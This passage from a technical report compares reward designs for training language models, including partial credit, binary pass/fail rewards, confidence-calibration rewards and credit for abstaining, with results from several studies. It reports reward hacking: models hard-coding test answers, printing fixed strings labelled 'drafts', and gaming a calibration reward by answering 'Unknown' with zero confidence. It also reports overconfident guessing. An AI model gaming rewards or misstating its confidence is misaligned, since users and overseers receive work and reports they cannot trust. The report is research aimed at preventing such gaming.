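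The proof for positive similarity covers only a limited range of strong resemblance, and there is no simple way to determine the relevant similarity between two programs written by a language model. Still, the result means that the argument for binary rewards must show both that partial successes are common and that they differ enough from full successes that practising one does little to improve the other.

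### Two instructions at once

Shang and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of constraints from the IFBench benchmark. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that a response satisfied, and the other rewarded only responses that satisfied both. The model wrote 96 responses per prompt at each step and trained for 1,000 steps.

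Some pairs combined an easy constraint with a much harder one, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the model was initially noticeably more likely to satisfy one constraint, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the binary reward could teach both. When the two constraints were initially about equally likely to be satisfied, both rewards tended to work well. The researchers found similar patterns with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

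The binary reward was much less reliable than this comparison suggests. On the Qwen pair where it had the advantage, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Fixing the random seed didn't remove the variation, because small differences in GPU calculations changed which responses the model sampled. A designer who could do only one run would have to choose between partial credit, which would probably teach the easy constraint, and the binary reward, which had a roughly even chance of teaching both constraints or neither.

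Shang and colleagues report two other pairs of constraints that had an equally uneven start but gave different results. One pair required using every standard punctuation mark and naming at least seven people from a list. The other required starting with a verb and counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7. With partial credit, the model quickly learned both constraints in each pair. With the binary reward, it did as well on one pair but learned neither constraint in the other.

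A large gap in starting probability is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't determine which reward will work better. Some constraints are hard to satisfy by chance but easy to learn once the model gets credit for them. The theory's point about similarity might explain some of these cases, but the researchers did not measure how similar the model's partial and full successes were.

### A small reward for any program that runs

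The IFBench rewards gave credit for something the user had asked for, whereas *Agnostics* tested a reward of 0.2 for wrong programs that ran without an error. The paper trained Qwen 3 4B to write Lua on 5,369 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces. It compared two models trained with this partial reward to its main model, which received only the binary reward.

The scores below are the percentage of attempts that solved the problem completely. The first column of scores is for a version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The second is for 105 Codeforces problems that the researchers kept out of training.

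| Reward during training | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Partial credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| Partial credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The difference on LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence than it looks. While comparing training settings, the team trained two more models with the binary reward and the same group size and temperature. These scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so one did slightly worse than the better partial-credit model. Averaging the three binary runs shrinks the gap to about two points.

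On the held-out Codeforces problems, the gap is 9 to 11 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, although only one binary model was scored on them. These problems also resemble the training problems more closely. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to exploit the partial reward.

The programs that printed a fixed string support that conclusion. The models often called such an answer a "draft". The team also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, which the model can see in the prompt. The models were very likely to exploit that reward too, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers.

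The 0.2 reward has the most influence on problems that the model rarely or never solves, which are the ones where it needs help. If the model solves a problem at least one time in five, its average reward on that problem is at least 0.2, so a fixed string has no positive advantage.

Even so, both partial-credit models learned Lua, scoring far above the original model's 11.0% on LiveCodeBench. The experiment shows that a badly chosen partial reward can encourage a useless strategy while a model is learning, and that strategy probably reduces how much the model learns. It is weaker evidence about rewards that are harder to earn without making progress. Calling the programs drafts presented them as unfinished, so the experiment isn't evidence that partial credit made the models overstate their success.

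### Why DeepCoder required every test to pass

Agentica and Together AI rejected partial credit when training DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a coding model they released in 2025. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test they sampled for the problem, and 0 otherwise. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, they wanted to keep the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or solving only easy edge cases. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* also gives the risk of reward hacking as the reason.

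The first of these behaviours is the hard-coding that *Agnostics* reports. The second doesn't require a trick, since a model can earn partial credit by solving only the easy cases. Requiring every test to pass removes the reward for both, provided the tests are demanding. If none of the tests for the bookings function contained an overlap, returning the list unchanged would earn the full binary reward.

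DeepCoder's developers dealt with this partly through their choice of tests. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program had to pass all of the problem's 15 hardest tests to earn a reward, with a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. The brute-force matrix program that passed 84% of its tests and then timed out would probably have earned nothing.

Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the model's documentation, reports that training with a strict reward raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%. This shows that a strict reward can improve an already capable model. The documentation also records the developers' fears about partial credit, but it gives no results for a version trained that way, so it doesn't show that partial credit would have done worse.

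At least one direct comparison favours a form of partial credit. *VeRPO* (2026) rewards programs for passing some of the tests but ties that credit to full success. Its largest gain over a pass-or-fail reward was 8.83%, measured by how often the model's first program was correct. That gain was not typical, and the method is more elaborate than rewarding programs by the share of tests they pass. But the result shows that giving failed programs different rewards doesn't always cause the harm seen in the *Agnostics* experiment.

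### Learning from very rare successes

Supporters of binary rewards can answer the all-fail problem by pointing out that training needs few successes. *Agnostics* trained Qwen 3 4B to write Fortran, although only 158 of the original model's roughly 172,000 attempts at the training problems (0.09%) had succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly, only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would have contained one. The reward was zero for the first several training steps.

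The model learned anyway. During training it wrote about 11,400 correct programs, 6.6% of its attempts, and its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from 0% to 15%. As correct programs become more common in such a run, the model has more groups to learn from.

The researchers had collected several of the model's faulty Fortran programs, asked OpenAI's o3 to explain the mistakes, and added the resulting advice to the training prompts. The advice only had to raise the initial success rate slightly. They left it out when testing the trained model, so the 15% reflects what the model had learned. Better prompts are another way to get the first successes without rewarding failures.

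Rewarding only complete success has limits. Two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, did not improve after training on the Codeforces problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard. Agentica partly avoided this issue by filtering part of DeepCoder's data before training to keep problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Filtering makes a binary reward more informative by removing problems the model can't yet solve, but those may be the ones a developer most wants it to learn.

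Shang and colleagues accept that partial credit can help when full success is almost absent at the start. They cite the switch from pass rate to binary reward in the Manufactoria experiment and suggest studying rewards that change between prompts and over the course of training. The right moment to switch depends on how many attempts the model makes. In the worked example, each attempt has a 1% chance of full success, so a group of 8 attempts contains a full success only about 8% of the time, while a group of 96 contains one about 62% of the time. A developer who can run large groups can therefore withdraw partial credit earlier, before the model settles on the half-right answer.

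## The case for paying models to state honest confidence

Partial credit and binary rewards both depend only on the answer. The function that returns the bookings unchanged gets the same reward whether the model calls it finished or gives it a 2% chance of working, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. Some researchers therefore want the model to state its confidence and part of the reward to depend on how accurate that figure is.

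### Putting a price on confidence

Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared gap that the Brier score uses:

```
reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

right answer:  1 − (1 − q)²
wrong answer:  −q²
```

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

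```
p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q²  =  2pq − q²  =  p² − (q − p)²
```

The last form shows that the reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | RLCR | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.30 |
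| 30% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 95% | −0.33 | 0.30 |

The correctness term is needed to keep the reward from favoring deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt at this question would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score. Under RLCR, the wrong answer still earns 0, but the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average.

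RLCR is a form of partial credit, since a wrong answer stated with 10% confidence receives a reward of −0.01 and one stated with certainty receives −1. But it rewards accurate estimates of the chance of failure and gives no credit for getting closer to a solution.

### What each reward did to calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 maths problems. They tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on and on several other question sets.

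| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

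RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy on the trained tasks, though an error of 0.21 or 0.25 on other tasks is still large. The change in reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. With the same instruction, the binary-reward model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

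A developer can also keep the binary reward and train a second model to judge the first model's answers. This method had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On maths, it matched RLCR's ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). However, the second model was as large as the first, and its calibration was usually worse than RLCR's on other tasks.

In the table, binary rewards worsened calibration only on untrained tasks, where ECE rose by 0.04 to 0.06. ECE fell on the trained tasks because a model that is always nearly certain becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right.

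Later experiments with Qwen3-8B also gave mixed results. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that binary-reward training on maths cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.20 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.32 on code, which the model had not trained on. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used a different measure of overconfidence. After training, it rose from 0.31 to 0.36 when they took confidence from the model's token probabilities, but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 when they asked the model to state its confidence. These results are good evidence that binary rewards leave models overconfident, but whether training with them makes overconfidence worse depends on the task and on how researchers measure confidence.

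### Whether honesty costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR improves calibration but worsens reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, their RLCR model scored 32.8%, against 40.0% for a binary-reward model that also had to state its confidence, a difference of about two problems. Over five maths benchmarks, the gap was 0.9 points (56.5% against 57.4%). The binary-reward model scored 60.4% when the team took its confidence from token probabilities instead, so much of the apparent loss in accuracy may come from asking for a confidence figure that the model had never been trained to give.

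They explain the tradeoff with a proof that the updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on its right answers and 80% on its wrong ones, and gets 40% of answers right. Its average confidence is 84%, far above its accuracy. Training that raises accuracy to 50% makes the 90% figure more common, so average confidence rises to 85%, but better calibration seems to require lowering it. According to the proof, this conflict exists whenever a model is overconfident and states higher confidence on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

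In this example, though, accuracy rose by ten points and confidence by only one, so the gap shrank from 44 points to 35. The proof does not account for this improvement because it treats accuracy as a fixed target in deriving the calibration update. If the aim is to reduce the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, an update that raises accuracy in this way never widens the gap, because confidence cannot rise by more than accuracy does.

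A shared reward can still interfere with reasoning in practice. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, but three state 90% confidence and the fourth states 10%. Their RLCR rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.19, which gives the fourth an advantage of −0.60. Since GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, the update discourages the fourth answer's correct reasoning along with its poor confidence figure.

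Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), avoids this by rewarding the reasoning and confidence tokens separately. The advantage for the reasoning tokens depends only on whether the answer is correct. The advantage for the confidence tokens depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target that combines the correctness of that answer with the success rate of the whole group. A single outcome is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success, and including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy. In the team's maths tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

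This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration. Their theorem describes the best possible policy, whose confidence equals its chance of success. Ma and colleagues' conflict concerns single updates to a model that is still overconfident, and training may stop long before the model reaches the best policy.

Fan and colleagues later compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, with three training runs per method. In this comparison, they tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on.

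| Reward | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 70.6% | 0.20 | 58.1% | 0.18 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 | 55.3% | 0.08 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.22 | 57.6% | 0.15 |

These results support the claim that RLCR lowers accuracy, by about two to three points, and that separate rewards avoid most of the loss. But DCPO lost its advantage in calibration, and on maths it was no better calibrated than the model trained with a binary reward.

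DCPO's penalty may be part of the reason. It is the absolute gap between confidence and target, but the team's calibration theorem assumes a proper scoring rule, under which a model scores best on average by stating the true probability. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. If the target gives equal weight to the answer's correctness and the group's success rate, it is 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. Because wrong answers are more common, the model minimizes the average gap by always stating 15%, half its true success rate.

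### Which rewards a model can game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards of this kind are safe. They let a right answer with confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one earn g(c), where f and g can be any smooth functions. A model has no incentive to give wrong answers on purpose, or to misstate its confidence, if three conditions hold:

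```
f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c     for every confidence c
this shared value is never positive
f(c) ≥ g(c)                     as c approaches 0
```

The equality makes the expected reward level off at the true probability, and the sign condition makes that point a maximum. The last condition ensures that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one even when the model states almost no confidence. RLCR meets all three, since both ratios equal −2 and right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence.

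Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the last condition, because a right answer with zero confidence then scores −1, while a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. A model that tries to answer correctly and honestly states its probability of success, p, scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. At p = 0.3 the average is −0.12, so the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

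Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The figures show accuracy on HotpotQA questions after they removed two paragraphs from each, sometimes the relevant ones.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

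With the doubled penalty, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, where honest attempts earn the least reward. In some cases it gamed the reward by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The doubled penalty also reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, but did almost no damage on BigMath. So models don't always game a reward that they could game in theory.

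Some safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than others. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. If the true probability is 50%, stating either 70% or 30% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Another safe reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Here, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055 and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032, so a model whose estimate of its chances is uncertain does better to err on the low side.

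Tan and colleagues put these rewards on a spectrum, with correctness alone at the overconfident end because it doesn't penalize overstated confidence. Across their models and datasets, training with rewards nearer that end generally produced more overconfident models. The exception was a Qwen3-4B model whose answers were often in the wrong format. However, rewarding caution could reduce accuracy. On the easier DeepMath-103K problems, the reward with the logarithm gave an accuracy of 33.1%, compared with 51.1% for RLCR and 53.1% for correctness alone. The theory covers only answers that are completely right or wrong, not cases where the confidence target is a partial score.

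### Reading confidence without asking for it

Fan and colleagues think the problem comes from making the model write its confidence as text. In their tests, models used only a few different figures and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers. On code, about half of the DCPO model's answers had the same highest figure, so a user couldn't narrow down that half by setting a stricter threshold.

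Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, that the model doesn't use for anything else. When the model reaches the point where it would state a confidence, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two tokens as its next word:

```
confidence = probability of H / (probability of H + probability of L)
```

The result can be any value between 0 and 1. Because it is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly towards the outcome. With RLCR and DCPO, the model instead samples a figure and receives a reward for it, and training gradually makes better figures more likely.

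In tests by Fan and colleagues, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration on both maths and code. When they trained models on code and tested them on maths, CREDO's expected calibration error was 0.12, against 0.17 for RLCR and 0.34 for the binary reward. CREDO also gave extra weight to answers whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence. Removing that weighting lowered maths accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% in one run, so the accuracy gain did not come only from the new way of reading confidence.

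The team also found that binary-reward models had more information about their own errors than their stated confidence showed. For each model, the researchers averaged over the confidence digits it might have written instead of using the one it sampled. On maths, this raised the binary-reward model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, but its ECE hardly changed (0.199 to 0.192). The model could rank its answers fairly well but still overstated its chances of being right. A developer can use this readout to rank answers, but it doesn't by itself stop the model from writing "this handles all cases" in its reply.

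### Credit for "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to let the model decline to answer and give it some reward for doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent facts partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Only one of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

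Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.3. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing pays when the model's chance of being right is above 30%. If abstaining earns nothing, any chance of success makes guessing worthwhile. In a follow-up paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that credit for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty for errors:

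```
abstaining earns t, a wrong answer earns 0
    is equivalent to
abstaining earns 0, a wrong answer earns −t / (1 − t)
```

Credit of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a penalty of about 0.43, and a penalty of 1 corresponds to a break-even point of 50%.

This is a kind of partial credit, but unlike a pass rate, it is the same for every question and requires no progress towards an answer.

An abstention reward is also closely related to RLCR. Tan and colleagues show that rewards like RLCR are weighted averages over abstention rules with every possible break-even point. Stating 30% confidence is equivalent to answering under every rule with a break-even point below 30% and abstaining under the rest. A stated confidence therefore lets the user choose the threshold later, whereas an abstention reward fixes it during training.

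In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it search results.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

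The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward halved the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by less than four points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that telling models about a penalty is a poor substitute for training with one. They warned 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on obscure factual questions and found that they did abstain more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

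### When models abstain too much

Credit for abstaining can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%. Wrong answers fell by only 3.6 percentage points, while right answers fell by 6.1. The team calls this much abstaining excessive, but its main score gives no credit for abstaining. If the test also gave 0.5 for abstaining, the more cautious model would score higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2.

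R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to copy the answer "I don't know" on questions it failed, failed more clearly. In the same project, a model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. It got only 2.4% right, although the original model solved 83.0%.

A large enough penalty can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with several penalties. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained mostly on the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only about 10% of them by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

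Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even when the model knows many answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. The model has a 90% chance of being right on 40% of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering everything earns −1.08 points per question on average, while answering only the questions it knows would earn +0.24. But if the model's decision to answer depends largely on a tendency shared across questions, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to answer less often on all of them, including those it knows.

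As answers become rare, training has fewer to learn from, and the push to answer known questions weakens. Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the penalty's pull weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.08 towards 0, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

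GRPO adds another distortion by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one output in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Answering then breaks even at a 50% chance of being right, even if the designer chose a penalty that set the break-even point at 75%.

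The full proof does not cover ordinary language models, but Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in one with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten updates, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve. They recommend requiring both an answer and a confidence figure every time during training, with a reward like RLCR's, so that the model keeps producing answers that training can improve. They would apply a threshold only when people use the model.

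This advice may have a drawback. Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR-style model on maths with their own models, which were trained for particular error penalties. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but theirs scored higher when errors were penalised. With a penalty of 10, their model gave wrong answers 2.75% of the time, down from 11.4% with no penalty. However, it also abstained on 34% of the problems, and its share of right answers fell from about 89% to 63%.

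## Whether a higher test score means a program is closer to working

Supporters of partial credit guess that a failed program with a higher pass rate usually needs less repair, while supporters of binary rewards guess that it only handles the easy tests. Li and colleagues at Nanjing University have tested this most directly so far.

### The same training with two rewards

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 Python problems, mostly contest-style. At each of 768 steps, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. They trained one copy of each model with its pass rate as the reward and another with a binary reward, keeping everything else the same. They then tested the trained models on 403 held-out problems, measuring how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 16 did.

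Most runs used GRPO. One comparison used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each program's reward with the average reward of the other 15 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | Sixteen attempts, binary | Sixteen attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
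| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The two rewards roughly tied when models had one attempt at each problem, except with Qwen3-4B, where the pass-rate reward did 2.2 points worse. With sixteen attempts, the pass-rate reward did worse in every comparison. If a model matches another on single attempts but solves fewer problems in sixteen, its successes are concentrated on fewer problems. That would fit the worry that partial credit makes a model settle early on one approach, though Li and colleagues did not measure how varied the programs were.

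The deficit is small. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the binary copy solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate copy missed, and the reverse happened on 8. A fair coin tossed 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The other comparisons point the same way, but they reuse the same 403 problems, so they add less evidence than new experiments would. It is safer to conclude that pass-rate reward didn't help than that it did harm.

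The training problems are more informative because they include the ones that partial credit is supposed to help the model solve. The two copies of the DeepSeek model had the same result on 97% of them, both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. Each copy also solved about 50 that the other didn't. Changing the reward therefore gained only about 6% of the 800 or so problems that one copy failed, and lost about as many others.

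Pass-rate reward made the DeepSeek model learn faster at first under GRPO, but this advantage faded, and it was much weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can reinforce the best of several failed programs nearly as strongly as a lone success, even when the failures' scores barely differ. RLOO omits this division, so small differences in score have only small effects.

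### Why the extra signal didn't help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate gave little extra information because a program that fails one test often fails them all. In groups where scores differed, 47.2% of programs scored strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of these groups contained at least three different scores.

They then checked which way the updates pushed the model. From an early stage of the pass-rate run, they took 392 problems on which all 16 programs had failed. For each one they obtained a correct program from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They made one small training update from the 16 failures and measured how it affected the correct program, which the update itself never used:

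```
effect = log-probability of the correct program after the update
         − log-probability of the correct program before it
```

The effect was close to zero, but it should have been clearly positive if a higher pass rate meant a program was closer to correct. When the team added a reworded version of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the effect became noticeably positive, whether the other programs received their pass rates or zero as rewards.

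Some of that contrast is built in, since reinforcing a paraphrase of a program nearly always makes the original more likely. The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, over a single update, so it could miss progress towards a different solution or progress that builds up over many steps. A binary reward would have had no effect on these groups. The probe therefore explains why the pass rate gained so little from failed groups, but it doesn't show that these groups were more useful under the binary reward.

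Next, the team repeated the probe on 20 of the problems, using one failed program at a time. Within many groups, some programs' updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled out when added together.

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one to identify the kind of failure. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), training would have reinforced at least one harmful program while discouraging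 at least one helpful one.

In the other 63.5% of mixed groups, the best fixable program scored at least as high as the best unfixable one, so the pass rate is a poor guide but still has some use. A group of 16 programs counts toward the 57.4% if it has just one misplaced program of each kind. That share also varied with the judge and its instructions. Li and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions with two judge models, and the share ranged from 21.5% to 57.4%, never exceeding 27% when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The share of groups in which a harmful program scored highest was steadier, at 29% to 37%. Li and colleagues did not report whether the programs labelled harmful were the ones whose updates made the correct solution less likely, so the labels are a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of the cancelling.

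### A slow program and a broken one

The brute-force matrix program from the start of this report comes from this study, and it shows that a program can score high with the wrong method. The task is to replace each cell of a matrix with the product of all the other cells, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 12,345. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the correct output has rows (24, 12) and (8, 6).

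The program multiplies all the cells in the matrix together and then divides the product by each cell. For a matrix containing 1, 2, 3 and 4, it computes 24/1, 24/2, 24/3 and 24/4. This is quick and correct on small matrices. But the product of 100,000 nine-digit numbers is about 900,000 digits long, and the program must divide it 100,000 times, so it ran out of time after passing 84% of the tests.

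Taking remainders early to keep the numbers small doesn't fix the method, because division doesn't work on remainders. If one cell is 12,345, the remainder of the full product is 0, and dividing 0 by 12,345 can't recover the product of the other cells. A program that works at full size avoids division. For each cell, it multiplies the product of everything before the cell by the product of everything after it, and takes the remainder at each step.

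Suppose another program uses this method but includes the cell itself by mistake. It gives wrong answers on nearly every test, although a one-line change would fix it. If it passes 10% of the tests and two other failures pass 30% each, the average is 0.385. The slow program's advantage is +0.455 and the nearly right one's is −0.285. Training then makes the model more likely to divide and less likely to use the method that works. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their real group, where a lower-scoring program had a logical error but was more useful to learn from.

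The slow program is arguably the better of the two for a user with small matrices, because it gives right answers on small inputs. For training, the better program is the one that makes a full success more likely in later batches. Human programmers often start with a slow version and speed it up, but speeding this one up means discarding its central idea.

### Giving hard tests more weight

A natural fix is to give easy tests less weight. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced VeRPO, measured how much easy tests dominate. It counted a test as easy for Qwen3-8B if over 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems, more than nine tenths of the tests were already easy. Tests of medium difficulty became easy too as training went on. On a problem with 92 easy tests and 8 hard ones, a program that passes only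 the easy tests scores 0.92, while one that passes five hard tests but fails ten easy ones scores 0.87. The plain pass rate also ended below the binary reward in the paper's Codeforces experiment.

*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter model, describes an earlier attempt at such a fix. Xiaomi borrowed the idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks of varying difficulty. The team ran several models on each problem, sorted the tests into levels by how often the models' programs passed them, and gave each level its own share of the reward.

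Suppose a problem has six easy tests worth 0.3 in total and four hard tests worth 0.7. A program passes five easy tests and two hard ones. Under MiMo's soft scheme, each passed test adds an equal share of its level's points, so the program gets 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. Under the strict scheme, a program gets a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and all easier levels. This program failed an easy test, so it gets 0.

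Li and colleagues built their own version of the soft scheme because Xiaomi hadn't published all the details. The DeepSeek model trained on it with GRPO scored 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with sixteen, no better than when the reward was the plain pass rate. The matrix example suggests this is because extra weight on hard tests lowers the slow program's score but can't raise the score of a program that fails almost every test over a single mistake.

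They also tried pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and binary reward for the remaining 512, a schedule similar to the one that worked on the Manufactoria puzzles. This scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as binary reward throughout. The switch recovered what pass-rate reward had lost on sixteen attempts but gained nothing more. The outcomes probably differed because the Manufactoria model had never solved its puzzles before training, while these models could already solve many of their problems and so could learn from binary reward from the start.

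### Larger models and faulty tests

The Nanjing experiments used models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and the same training settings for every reward. Neither algorithm had a critic, the second network that older methods use. Partial scores might have a different effect in training with a critic. Later results on larger models are somewhat more favorable to partial credit.

In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on contest problems with a much smaller partial reward. A program received 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of its pass rate otherwise. They compared this with a binary reward on three sets of tests.

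| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, binary | LiveCodeBench, small partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| New tests, with invalid ones filtered out | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| New tests, unfiltered | 66.0% | 67.2% |

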